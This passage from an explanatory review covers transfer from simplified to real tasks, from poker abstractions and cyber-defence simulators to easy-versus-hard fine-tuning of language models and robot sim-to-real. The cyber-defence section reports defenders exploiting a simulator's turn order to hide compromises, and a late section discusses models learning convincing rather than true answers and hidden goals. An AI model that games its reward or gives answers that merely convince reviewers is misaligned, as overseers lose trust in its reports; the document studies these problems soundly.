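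Waugh and colleagues also used this game to show that making an abstraction more realistic can produce a worse strategy. If the designer leaves out c as well, any strategy that plays B at least 62.5% of the time is an equilibrium of the abstract game, and these strategies guarantee between 3.75 and 5.33 in the full game. Putting c back makes the abstract game more realistic, but its only equilibrium guarantees just 3.27 in the full game.

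Waugh and colleagues then checked whether this happens in actual poker. They used Leduc Hold'em, a small version with six cards: two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets a private card and bets, then a shared card appears and they bet again. A player whose card pairs with the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. They solved many abstract versions of the game and calculated the exploitability of the first player's strategy in the full game, measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

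| What the player can tell apart | What the opponent can tell apart | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| King or not | King or not | 272.2 |
| All three private cards | All three private cards | 359.9 |
| Everything | All three private cards | 491.0 |
| No private cards | Everything | 219.3 |
| All three private cards | Everything | 55.2 |
| Everything | Everything | 0 |

A player learns only whether the shared card pairs with their private card, not which card it is, except where the table lists "everything".

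When both players could tell a jack from a queen, the resulting strategy was more exploitable (359.9) than when they could not (272.2). Adding bet sizes could also make the strategy more exploitable in a no-limit version. When both players could raise only by betting all their chips, exploitability was 238.0. Adding a pot-sized bet raised it to 373.3. Adding a half-pot bet as well then lowered it to 185.4, and adding a double-pot bet to those lowered it to 94.0.

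Simplifying the opponent made the strategy more exploitable than simplifying the player did. A player that couldn't see its own private card, but had prepared for an opponent that could see everything, was exploitable for 219.3, compared with 491.0 for a player that could see everything but had prepared for an opponent with blurred vision. Leaving out the opponent's abilities is a relaxation, because the strategy no longer has to survive everything a real opponent could do. Leaving out the player's own abilities is a restriction, which makes it play less well but still prepares it for everything the opponent can do.

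Waugh and colleagues prove that a finer abstraction for the player cannot worsen the strategy's worst-case result if the opponent in the abstract game keeps all its real options. The solver then looks for the strategy with the best worst-case result against real opponents, and a finer abstraction only gives it more strategies to choose from. But a game in which one side keeps all its options is usually too large to solve.

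The problem remains even with the best equilibrium of the abstract game. An abstract game can have many equilibria, and some are much less exploitable than others in the full game. For a player that sees everything and faces an opponent that can tell only a jack from the other two cards, the solver found an equilibrium with an exploitability of 345.7, while the best had 232.9. But when both players could tell all three cards apart, even the best equilibrium had an exploitability of 357.7, well above the 272.2 of the one the solver found in the coarser game.

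However, the program that had solved the largest abstract game generally won the annual computer poker competition in those years, as Waugh and colleagues acknowledge. The opponents were other programs, though, not perfect players who knew the strategy, so a strategy could win despite a serious weakness if no opponent found it. Leduc Hold'em is also much smaller than the competition games, so its results don't show how often refinement makes a strategy worse in those games.

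No-limit poker adds a further problem during play, because a real opponent can make bets that don't exist in the abstract game. If the opponent bets five chips into a pot of four, a program whose abstract game has only pot-sized bets will probably treat the bet as four chips. Its count of the pot is then wrong for the rest of the hand, and an opponent can cause this error on purpose. Re-solving the rest of the hand during play, with the real bet and the real pot, avoids this error. The new solution still simplifies later bets and cards, and it depends on an assumption about which cards the opponent would have bet with.

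### Artefacts in simulated computer networks

Outside games, nobody can list everything an opponent might do. Researchers building automated defences for computer networks still have to train them against simulated attackers, because a system that makes mistakes while learning on a working network could do real damage. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 25 people from universities, industry and government who have worked on this. It warns that cheap, simple simulators contain artefacts, meaning features with no counterpart in a real network. A system that learns to rely on these artefacts may do very well in the simulator but behave badly and unpredictably outside it. Navigation agents have similarly learned to rely on a simulator's collision rule.

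Some of the artefacts they describe concern the attacker, who often follows one fixed script, so a defence that works against that script may fail against other attackers. If the simulator has no ordinary users, a defender can also learn to protect the network in ways that would disrupt legitimate traffic, because the simulator doesn't penalise this. Other artefacts reveal information that would normally be hidden. For example, simulators often show the defender directly which computers the attacker controls, which Hicks and colleagues call a "magic" observation because no monitoring tool could supply it.

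These are experts' warnings, not measurements of how much performance drops in practice. Hicks and colleagues also mention a British defence programme that tried to move a defender from a simulator called PrimAITE to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. The programme had some success, but only after a lot of engineering work to fix mismatches between the two.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, measured one artefact in detail, the turn-taking between attacker and defender. They used Yawning Titan, a simulator in which an attacker spreads along a line of connected computers. The defender's actions include restoring a computer and placing a decoy. In the usual setup, the attacker moves first in each step, and the simulator calculates the reward after the defender responds. If the attacker takes over a computer and the defender restores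 it within the same step, neither the reward nor the defender's next observation shows the takeover.

Some defenders learned to restore a computer on every step. They got the full reward of 100 in runs of 100 steps, as if the network had never been compromised. But when Bates and colleagues counted the computers the attacker controlled in the middle of each step, the average was 0.9. The attacker was getting in on about nine steps out of ten and losing its foothold before it could use it. In a real network, an attacker doesn't have to wait for the defender to respond.

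When the defender moved first instead, systems trained with the same reward placed decoys on more than 99% of steps and hardly ever restored anything. Changing only the order of moves thus changed the best behaviour almost completely. When the order could vary, systems mixed the two strategies and did much worse, with an average of 6.9 computers under attack compared with 0.9 and 0.3 for the two fixed orders. Bates and colleagues always tested a defender with the order it had trained on, so they measured how hard each version was, not how well a strategy transfers between versions. Still, a defender that has learned only to place decoys has not learned to recover a computer if the attacker gets in first.

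### Rewards that stand in for the real goal

A simplified task also needs a reward, and the usual rewards for network defence combine many hand-chosen numbers. One reward that Bates and colleagues tested, modelled on common practice, subtracts 1 for every computer the attacker controls, 0.5 for restoring a computer, 0.25 for placing a decoy and 0.1 for doing nothing. Two restorations are therefore as bad as leaving one computer under the attacker's control for a step, and nobody has shown that this ratio is right. A learner that maximises the total reward will make whatever trade-offs the numbers imply.

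Bates and colleagues compared rewards of this kind with much simpler ones. They did 25 training runs with each reward for every network size, from 2 to 50 computers, and every order of moves. The figures are the average number of computers the attacker controlled.

| Reward on each step in Yawning Titan | Compromised computers |
|---|---|
| +1 if none are compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| +1 if none are compromised | 2.69 |
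| −1 per compromised computer, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 |
| −1 per compromised computer | 6.29 |
| −1 if all are compromised | 10.29 |

They conclude that detailed rewards bias learners towards worse and riskier strategies. The table supports the recommendation to use simple rewards, provided that the learner receives them often enough. The penalty that applies only when the whole network has fallen did worst, and it gives the learner less and less to learn from as the learner improves.

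The results are weaker evidence that learners were exploiting a flawed reward. A reward that subtracts 1 per compromised computer is very close to the real goal, yet training on it did no better than training on the version with arbitrary action penalties. When the attacker moved first, learners trained on this reward averaged −493 per run. The strategy that restores a computer on every step never had a compromised computer at the end of a step, so it would have received the best possible score, 0. These learners therefore failed to maximise even the reward they were trained on, and too little optimisation seems to explain the results better than too much.

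Results were mixed in MiniCAGE, a more complicated simulator with 13 computers in three sections, where the attacker tries to get from the users' machines to an important server. Training with a reward of +1 for every step on which no computer was compromised and the attacker was in the users' section left an average of 1.29 computers compromised, against 1.41 with the simulator's standard detailed reward. In the worst 5% of cases, however, the standard reward did better, with 2.02 computers compromised against 3.11.

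The two rewards also led to different kinds of failure. Defenders trained with the standard reward let the attacker gain high-level access to machines in the middle section about 22 times per run, compared with 1.3 times with the simple reward. But they prevented nearly all disruption of the server, with 0.03 incidents per run against 0.28. Bates and colleagues consider the simple reward's strategy safer because it keeps the attacker among the least important machines. It would be safer against a real intruder who could use high-level access to steal data or wait for a better moment. But the simulated attacker only heads for the server, and the standard reward gave better protection against that attacker.

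## Easy and hard training examples in language models

The poker programs and network defenders learned their tasks from scratch. A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents (pretraining). It can then be trained for a particular task (fine-tuning), sometimes with only a few hundred examples. Researchers have asked whether fine-tuning on easy questions helps a model with hard ones, and more recently whether fine-tuning on hard questions helps with easy ones.

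Easy and hard questions are separate instances of one task, like air traffic exercises with three aircraft and with twelve. When a task is simplified by dropping a constraint, every solution to the original still works, but a correct answer to a hard question usually doesn't answer any easy one. A model can fail at simple counting while solving problems that most people can't. Some hard questions do contain easier ones. Each step of an eight-step arithmetic word problem would make an easy problem by itself, so a model that reliably solves the long problems must be able to do those steps. It may still fail on a short problem with unfamiliar wording.

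### What easy data leave out

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules when those rules fit the training data, which is called simplicity bias. Such a rule may be a shortcut, which works on the training examples for the wrong reason. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of telling aeroplanes from fireplaces by counting blue pixels. This works for many photographs but fails on a fireplace painted blue. A network that never sees a blue fireplace in training can rely on this shortcut and may not learn what an aeroplane looks like.

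They measure the complexity $K(p)$ of a model $p$ as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If $L_D(p)$ is the model's total error on dataset $D$, the best model is the one that minimises

$$L_D(p) + \beta K(p),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much error a more complex model has to remove to be worth having. They argue that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, behaves roughly as if it minimised a sum of this kind. Simple models already get the easy examples right, so training on easy examples alone tends to stop at a simple model.

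The distance from one task to another is then the length of the shortest program that turns a best model for the first into a best model for the second:

$$d_\beta(D_1 \to D_2) = \max_{p_1} \min_{p_2} \left[K(p_1, p_2) - K(p_1)\right].$$

Here $K(p_1, p_2)$ is the complexity of the two models together. The distance uses a maximum because a task can have several best models, and it has to account for the least convenient one to start from. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) describes the distance more simply as the additional structure a learner needs for the second task after solving the first.

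Suppose the model for a complex task has complexity 100, the model for a simple task has 20, and the two together have 115 because they share 5. The distance from the complex task to the simple one is $115 - 100 = 15$, and the distance back is $115 - 20 = 95$. Adapting from complex to simple thus requires much less additional complexity, which is consistent with the asymmetry. But a learner starting from nothing would need 20 for the simple task and 100 for the complex one, so solving the other task first saves 5 in both directions. The distance is asymmetric because one task is simpler, and it would be asymmetric even if the tasks had nothing in common.

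Achille and colleagues estimated distances between several image-recognition tasks. They found it easier to go from a complex task to a simple one than the reverse, for example from CIFAR-100, which has photographs of 100 kinds of object, to MNIST, which has handwritten digits. Their definition of distance makes that result almost inevitable, which weakens it as experimental support. The result also concerns further training, so it doesn't predict whether a finished strategy will work unchanged.

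The distance is also only a lower limit on how hard the adaptation is. Achille and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network trained on slightly blurred images could not learn to do well on sharp versions of the same images, although the two tasks are nearly identical. Blurring is a state abstraction, so the network could still handle sharp images if someone blurred them first. But its early training had led it to a solution that small improvements didn't turn into a good one for sharp images.

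### Early results in favour of easy data

Work on language models in 2024 seemed to contradict the idea that easy data teach too little. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested models on hard questions after showing them only easy ones. They used four sets of questions and several definitions of difficulty. In school science, for example, questions for grades 3 to 5 were easy and those for grade 8 were hard. Arithmetic word problems were easy if they took 2 or 3 steps and hard if they took 6 to 11.

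Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data also provide:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}},$$

where each term is a model's accuracy on the hard questions. If an untrained model gets 40% right, a model trained on hard questions 60% and one trained on easy questions 56%, the easy data recover 80% of the gap. This is one minus the relative loss defined earlier, with the untrained model in place of a random strategy.

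Llama-2-70b, a model with 70 billion parameters, usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. In the main experiments, its prompt contained only eight or ten solved examples before each question. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard examples cost twice as much to collect, spending the same budget on easy examples more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions. Easy examples also did better when 10% of their labels and 20% of the hard examples' labels were wrong.

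Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model few new skills and mostly bring out knowledge from pretraining. Ten easy questions would then be enough to make the model answer correctly in general. This also explains the contrast with networks trained from scratch, which have no such knowledge. The effect weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, examples from grade 8 recovered 74% of the performance gap, and those from grade 3 recovered 57%.

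These tests mainly measured transfer in one direction, so they can't show which direction is better. One hint about the other direction comes from fine-tuning on arithmetic problems. The model trained on easy examples did worse on hard problems than the model trained on hard examples, but the two did equally well on problems of all levels together. The model trained on hard examples must therefore have done worse on the easier problems.

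Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, studied producing solutions separately from judging them. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. A 34-billion-parameter model trained to imitate worked solutions scored 35.4% after training on all levels and 32.2% after training on only the easy ones. The test covered all five levels, and slightly more than half of its problems were hard. If the whole 3.2-point difference came from the hard problems, the gap on those would be about 6 points.

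Sun and colleagues then trained a second model, an evaluator, on easy problems to judge whether each step of a solution and its final answer were correct. Its scores helped pick out the right answer from many attempts, even on hard problems. The 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% this way with 1,024 attempts per problem, while a majority vote over 256 attempts gave 43% to 46%. They also used the evaluator's scores as a reward. A smaller model trained with this reward scored 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for one that had imitated solutions from all levels.

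A step in solving a hard problem may look much like a step in solving an easy one, so an evaluator can judge attempts at problems that the model it evaluates can't yet solve. But in the reward experiments, only the evaluator had to transfer from easy to hard, because the model practised on the hard questions themselves, without their answers.

### Testing both directions in ten steps

A larger comparison found limited transfer in both directions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that people are poor judges of what a language model finds hard. They collected the answers of thousands of models to six sets of questions and estimated difficulty with the Rasch model from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$, with

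$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is 2 higher has an 88% chance. According to this formula, a model that does well on hard questions does better on easy ones. But the formula describes models with broad training, and doesn't show how a model trained only on hard questions would do on easy ones.

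The estimates often disagreed with human measures. The number of reasoning steps correlated moderately with difficulty in one set of mathematics problems (0.49) and not at all in another (−0.08). In a set of professional and academic questions, those with longer answers were somewhat easier for the models (−0.28).

Kordi and colleagues divided each set of questions into ten equal bins by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Their main results are for the largest, Qwen2.5 14B:

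| Questions | Effect compared with no fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Professional and academic (MMLU-Pro) | Training on the easiest bin helped on nearby bins, but performance quickly degraded from the middle of the scale upwards |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | Training on the hardest bins made answers to easy questions worse |
| School science (ARC) | Almost no change in either direction |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | Moderate gains across bins, which did not appear for most bins in the Llama models |

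Transfer was best between neighbouring difficulty bins and weakened as the gap in difficulty grew, sometimes until the model did worse than before fine-tuning. This happened both from easy to hard questions and from hard to easy ones. A model that had improved on hard questions often gained nothing on easy ones, so a high score on a very difficult benchmark is weak evidence that a model will do well on easier questions.

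Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated transfer because many questions that people consider hard are easy for models. This can't be the whole explanation, since Hase and colleagues also tried a model-based measure of difficulty and still found strong transfer. Hase and colleagues also mainly used a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so a few easy examples could bring out a lot of ability it already had. Kordi and colleagues started from models that had received that training, so further training had less room to improve them and more ability to damage.

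Each bin contains only 117 science questions, so a score can easily be 4 points off by chance. The researchers left out the results for training and testing on the same bin, because the questions would have been identical. Without a model trained on other questions as difficult as the test questions, nobody can calculate how much accuracy each transfer lost. The experiment is good evidence that difficulty matters in both directions, but it doesn't provide the four numbers needed to say which direction loses more.

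### Reinforcement learning on hard problems

Results differ for reinforcement learning. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, measured how often a model solved each training problem before fine-tuning. They then trained it on only the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth or a random tenth, and tested it on new problems of all difficulty levels. The figures are percentage-point gains in accuracy.

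| Task and model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Arithmetic word problems, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Arithmetic word problems, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Tracking swapped objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Tracking swapped objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
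| Tracking swapped objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

Training on the hardest tenth of problems worked better than training on a sample that matched the test, even though most test problems were easier than that tenth. This supports transfer from hard to easy problems, but the reason has more to do with how the training method works than with what hard problems contain.

The method, GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing. When the model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem and gives $G$ answers, the chance of a mixed group is

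$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

When a model gives eight answers to a problem, the chance that the group is mixed, with both right and wrong answers, is 99% for a problem it solves half the time and 8% for one it solves 99% of the time. Qwen3-4B had a mixed group on 3.7% of its training steps with the easiest arithmetic problems and 34.1% with the hardest. Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker to begin with, had mixed groups on 20.9% of steps with the easiest problems and gained almost as much from them as from the hardest.

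The stronger models gained little from easy problems because they had hardly anything to learn from them, not because what they learned failed to transfer. The only test on much harder material used 15 competition questions. With eight attempts at each question, Qwen3-4B solved 6 after training on the hardest tenth of problems and 5 after training on the easiest tenth, a difference far too small to support a conclusion.

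The formula gives the same 8% for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, so problems can also be too hard. *RLVE* (2025) notes that training can stall completely at either extreme, and describes a system that keeps adjusting the difficulty to the model. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites problems the model never solves into versions it sometimes can. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. However, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies hard problems on which a model keeps earning some reward throughout training without ever improving. Its reasoning on these problems was often poor, which suggests some of the rewarded answers were right for bad reasons.

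### Longer games and larger mazes

In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text), to play Pac-Man. Unlike single questions, the game tests whether a model can keep a strategy going over hundreds of actions. In the experiments relevant here, the model read the maze as text and chose one of four directions at each step. It had to eat all the ordinary pellets while avoiding ghosts, with three spare lives and at most 512 actions.

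Training went through seven stages. The researchers tested each stage on eight held-out mazes, with 12 attempts per maze. The table shows the results just before the last stage became the main training task and 86 updates later.

| Stage | Maze | Ghosts | Pellets | Games cleared before | Games cleared after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11×11 | 2 | 50 | 91 of 96 | 96 of 96 |
| 5 | 13×13 | 2 | 80 | 83 of 96 | 96 of 96 |
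| 6 | 15×15 | 2 | 118 | 79 of 96 | 90 of 96 |
| 7 | 15×15 | 4 | 118 | 57 of 96 | 78 of 96 |

The system improved on stages 4 and 5 during this period without further training on them. Practice on the hard stage therefore helped with easier ones, although this isn't a clean test of hard-to-simple transfer because the system had trained on those stages earlier. The system also cleared 57 games at stage 7 before its main training reached that stage. Most of the skill carried over when the game went from two ghosts to four, a change that restored something the simpler version had left out.

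Wang and colleagues tested two saved versions of the system at stage 8 without further training. The versions had cleared 77 and 61 of 96 games at stage 7, but neither cleared any games at stage 8, which had the same number of ghosts but a larger maze, a different kind of layout and 192 pellets.

Because all three changed together, the experiment can't show which one caused the collapse. The limit of 512 actions may also have mattered. In one batch of training games, complete games at stage 7 took an average of 363 actions for 118 pellets, and at that pace 192 pellets would take about 590. But most games at stage 8 ended because the system ran out of lives (92 of 96 for one version and 84 for the other), so the limit can't be the only reason.

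The scores at stage 7 were unstable. Another version from the same run, between the two that the researchers tested at stage 8, cleared only 27 of 96 games at stage 7. Still, a system that cleared most games at one stage cleared none at the next, which shows how poorly a score can predict performance on a larger instance.

Results from shorter episodes can be misleading in the same way. During the last stage, the researchers often restarted training games from positions saved shortly before the system lost a life, to give it more practice at difficult moments. In one batch it won all 192 games, but 96 of the 132 restarts at stage 7 began with at most 15 of the 118 pellets left, and 48 of those began with a single pellet. In the next batch it won 114 of 120 restarted games at that stage, but only 16 of 36 that began normally.

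Restarted games weren't always easier. Over 50 earlier updates, the system won 65% of them, compared with 63% of complete games at that stage. How much a shorter episode inflates a system's win rate therefore depends on which part of the game it skips, and episodes that start from saved positions close to the end skip nearly all of it.

### When nobody can score the target task

All of these experiments had a correct answer or a finished game to check against. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, consider tasks with no such check. They are concerned with plans to have AI systems do much of the research on whether more advanced AI systems are safe. Part of that work is judging how strongly a set of experiments supports the conclusion that a system isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its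 own. Human judgement on such questions is systematically unreliable, so training on human approval would reward mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

One alternative is to train on an easier task with checkable answers, called a training proxy, and rely on transfer to the true task. Suppose the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A possible proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, a system could become excellent at the proxy without learning much about honesty. To find out, someone would have to score its work on the true task, which nobody can do reliably, so $J_M(\pi_{M'})$ in the notation used earlier is unknown.

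Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either understand generalisation well enough to predict the transfer without measuring it, or find better ways to judge the true task, for example by splitting it into parts that people can check. But some parts would still need difficult judgements, and their errors would be correlated.

The best reply is that training on easy questions did help with hard ones in the 2024 experiments, which led Hase and colleagues to conclude that supervising systems on hard tasks may be easier than people had thought. On this view, researchers don't have to measure transfer on every true task. If transfer works on many hard tasks whose answers they know but withhold from training, it will probably work on similar tasks whose answers nobody knows. Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose experiments of this kind, using questions that experts can judge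 and non-experts can't, or finished research that the system hasn't seen.

How widely this reply applies depends on how similar the unknown tasks are to the tested ones. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. In Pac-Man, extrapolating from the step between stages 6 and 7 would have wrongly predicted at least some wins at stage 8.

Transfer also depends on what the easy examples bring out in the model. If they bring out a general habit of giving true answers, as Hase and colleagues suggest, the habit could carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. But reviewers make few mistakes on easy questions, so true answers and convincing answers earn the same reward, and the model could learn to give either. Testing the model on hard questions with withheld answers can show which habit it learned, provided the questions are hard enough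 to fool the reviewers.

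## Training on harder versions, and when the simpler version teaches better

A hard version of a task can teach a strategy that works almost everywhere, but only if the learner manages to learn it. By Holding's inclusion argument, hard training usually transfers better, but learning is often easier on a simpler version. The language models, for instance, learned nothing from problems they never solved.

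Suppose a learner training on a target task would eventually succeed 95% of the time, but reaches only 40% in the month it has. If a strategy learned on a simplified version succeeds 70% of the time on the target task, the simplified version is the better place to train, even though its strategy falls 25 points short of what is possible. In the notation used earlier, $J_M(\pi_{M'})$ is higher than $J_M(\pi_M)$. The asymmetry fails here because training on the target never finished.

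### Making reality one case among many

Domain randomisation is a way to train on a harder version without knowing exactly what the target task is like. It works as follows:

1. The engineer lists the quantities that the simulator may get wrong, such as friction, mass or the delay of a motor.
2. For each one, the engineer chooses a range that probably includes the real value.
3. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws new values from these ranges and usually keeps them until the episode ends.
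4. The learner doesn't see the values, so it has to find a strategy that does well across all of them.

If $\xi$ stands for the values drawn and $M_\xi$ for the resulting task, the learner maximises the average $\mathbb{E}_\xi[J_{M_\xi}(\pi)]$. The real machine has its own set of values, and if they lie within the ranges, the real task is one that could have been drawn in training.

The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces the idea to a 1995 experiment that added random noise to a robot's sensors and motors during training. More recent methods change the simulator's physics directly. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2019 robot hand, which learned in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube and then did so with a real cube.

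A small example shows why such a strategy may need memory. Suppose a car's distance from the centre of its lane doubles at every step unless the car steers back. If $x_t$ is the distance and $u_t$ the steering, then

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - b\,u_t,$$

where $b$ is the steering gain, or how strongly the car responds. If $b = 1$, steering by $2x_t$ brings the car back to the centre in one step. If $b$ can lie anywhere between $1-w$ and $1+w$, steering by $2x_t$ is still the best fixed rule of this kind for the worst case, but it can leave the car up to $2w$ times as far out as before.

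| Range of steering gain | Largest share of the distance left after one step |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 20% |
| 0.6 to 1.4 | 80% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 100%, so the car may never return |
| 0.2 to 1.8 | 160%, so the car may leave the road |

A driver with memory can do much better. After one step, the driver can use the distance the car moved to calculate $b = (2x_t - x_{t+1})/u_t$. Steering by $2x/b$ on the second step then removes the remaining distance. This works for every range in the table if the gain stays the same and nothing else disturbs the car.

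*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) studies the same problem for a wider class of systems. It considers collections of systems that a linear rule can stabilise if it uses a short stretch of past observations, but that no fixed linear rule can stabilise.

Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, treat the simulator as a set of Markov decision processes, one for each setting of the unknown quantities. A strategy with memory can then work like a learning algorithm, first identifying which process it is in and then acting optimally there. Chen and colleagues use this connection to bound how far the strategy can fall short of the best one for the real system. They prove that transfer can succeed under mild conditions without any real-world training.

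Even a narrow range of variation can matter a great deal. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving systems in a simple simulator and tested them in CARLA, a more detailed one. They gave every simulated vehicle hidden steering and acceleration gains between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, the systems made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. One of the two networks had no memory, yet it completed 84% of its route on average in one set of tests. That fits the table, where a fixed rule works well for gains between 0.9 and 1.1.

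### What a wide range costs

Training for a range of conditions usually means doing less well in any particular one. If the real steering gain is 1.1, a system trained only on 1.1 brings the car back in one step. A system trained on gains from 0.9 to 1.1 leaves 20% of the distance uncorrected if it has no memory, and needs a second step if it has memory.

The other common drawback is excess caution. As in the noisy air traffic example, a system trained with larger errors than it will meet in use keeps aircraft further apart than necessary. A system with memory could learn that the current errors are small and reduce the margin, but only after observing them for a while.

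A good average can also hide a bad result in the setting that turns out to be real. Regret is never negative, so if ten equally likely settings have an average regret of 2 points, the regret in one of them could be as high as 20, and the training score wouldn't show which one.

If the range is too wide, the learner may find no useful strategy. Without memory, no single proportional steering rule works for every gain between 0.5 and 1.5. A strategy that uses memory can cover the whole range, but the learner has to discover it while many of its early attempts end off the road. If crashes carry a heavy penalty, the learner may stay parked instead of learning to steer.

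OpenAI's solution for the robot hand was to start with a single setting and widen each range as the system got better at it. The system could therefore handle most of the full range before it faced all of it.

### Starting with the easy version

A sequence of training tasks like this, usually ordered from easy to hard, is called a curriculum. Curricula are mainly used when rewards are sparse, meaning that a learner receives one only after doing nearly everything right. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and gives a reward only at the end. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in $2^{20}$ attempts, or roughly a million. Until its first success, it gets no reward that could indicate which choices are better.

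Now suppose the learner starts one choice from the end. It needs two attempts on average to get the reward. If it remembers what worked, it can then start two choices from the end, then three, and so on, averaging two attempts at each stage. The whole task takes about 40 attempts instead of a million. This works only if the trainer can place the system near the end of the task, as the researchers did when they restarted Pac-Man games from saved positions.

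A strategy learned at an easy stage can help at the next stage even if it rarely works there. A 1% success rate would count as a failure of zero-shot transfer, but it gives the learner occasional rewards to improve from.

In games and driving, a system can produce its own curriculum through self-play, or playing against copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that in driving, the other cars run the same strategy as the learner, so the traffic becomes more competent as the learner does, and nobody has to design the stages.

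Easy training can also leave habits that are hard to lose. Suppose the driver with the bridge and the detour has trained for so long with the bridge always open that the driver now takes the detour only once in 1,000 trips. On the target task, the detour is the better way to meet the deadline. Let $p$ be the chance that the driver takes the detour and $\Delta$ its advantage in average reward. A standard learner adjusts a number $\theta$ that sets this chance through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the slope it follows is

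$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

At $p = 0.5$ the slope is $0.25\Delta$, and at $p = 0.001$ it is about 250 times smaller. The driver rarely takes the detour and so gets little evidence that the detour is better. If the learner follows this slope in small steps, it needs about 77 times as long to reach a 90% chance of taking the detour as it would starting from $p = 0.5$. In this case the learner would be much better off without the easy stage.

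The students in Poisoned Doors that first copied their teacher had the same trouble when they later had to discover the locked door themselves. A trainer can reduce this trouble by moving on before the learner settles almost entirely on the easy strategy, or by rewarding the learner for continuing to vary its actions. Both methods leave the learner slightly worse at the easy stage, which doesn't matter if nobody intends to use it there.

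### A walking robot that trained without legs

The clearest case of a simpler simulator giving better results is in robot navigation. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained four-legged robots to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building, using a depth camera and position sensing. One kind of simulator calculated the forces on every leg 240 times a second. The other ignored the legs and moved the whole robot at whatever speed the strategy set, unless it would hit something.

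Without any retraining, they then ran the strategies on Spot, a commercial robot, in the lobby of an office building. Each row of the table covers three training runs, all tested on the same five routes.

| Training simulator | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Average number of commands | Times within 20 cm of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, with leg physics | 60% | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
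| iGibson, with leg physics | 20% | about 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Habitat, without leg physics | 93% | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |

The simulator without leg physics relaxes the task, because the robot never slips, lags or stumbles. This probably matters less on a real floor than one might expect, because Spot's built-in walking controller turns a requested speed into leg movements. The strategy only had to decide where to go, and leg physics has little effect on that decision.

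Truong and colleagues give two reasons for the result. First, the simpler simulator was much faster. For one of the robots, the learner got about 500 million steps of practice in three days, compared with 50 million in seven days with leg physics. The strategy learned in the simpler simulator did 12 points better, even when they tested both strategies with leg physics. Second, strategies trained with leg physics depended on the peculiarities of one simulator. One of them succeeded in 49.8% of runs in Habitat but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use versions of the same physics software.

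It is hard to tell how much each reason contributed. Truong and colleagues say they trained both kinds of strategy until performance stopped improving. If so, more practice with leg physics might not have helped much, and the dependence on one simulator would matter more. Habitat is also far faster than iGibson, so a strategy trained there with leg physics should have had more practice, but it did worse on the real robot than the one trained in iGibson. With 15 runs for each, that difference could easily be due to chance, though the difference between 100% and either of the other figures is less likely to be.

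Some realism did help. Truong and colleagues sent Spot 6,000 random commands, measured how far its actual speed differed from the requested speed, and added errors of that size to the simple simulator. Success stayed at 100%, but route efficiency, measured against the shortest possible route, rose from about 83% to 88% or 89%. Adding these measured errors was more useful than modelling the legs in detail.

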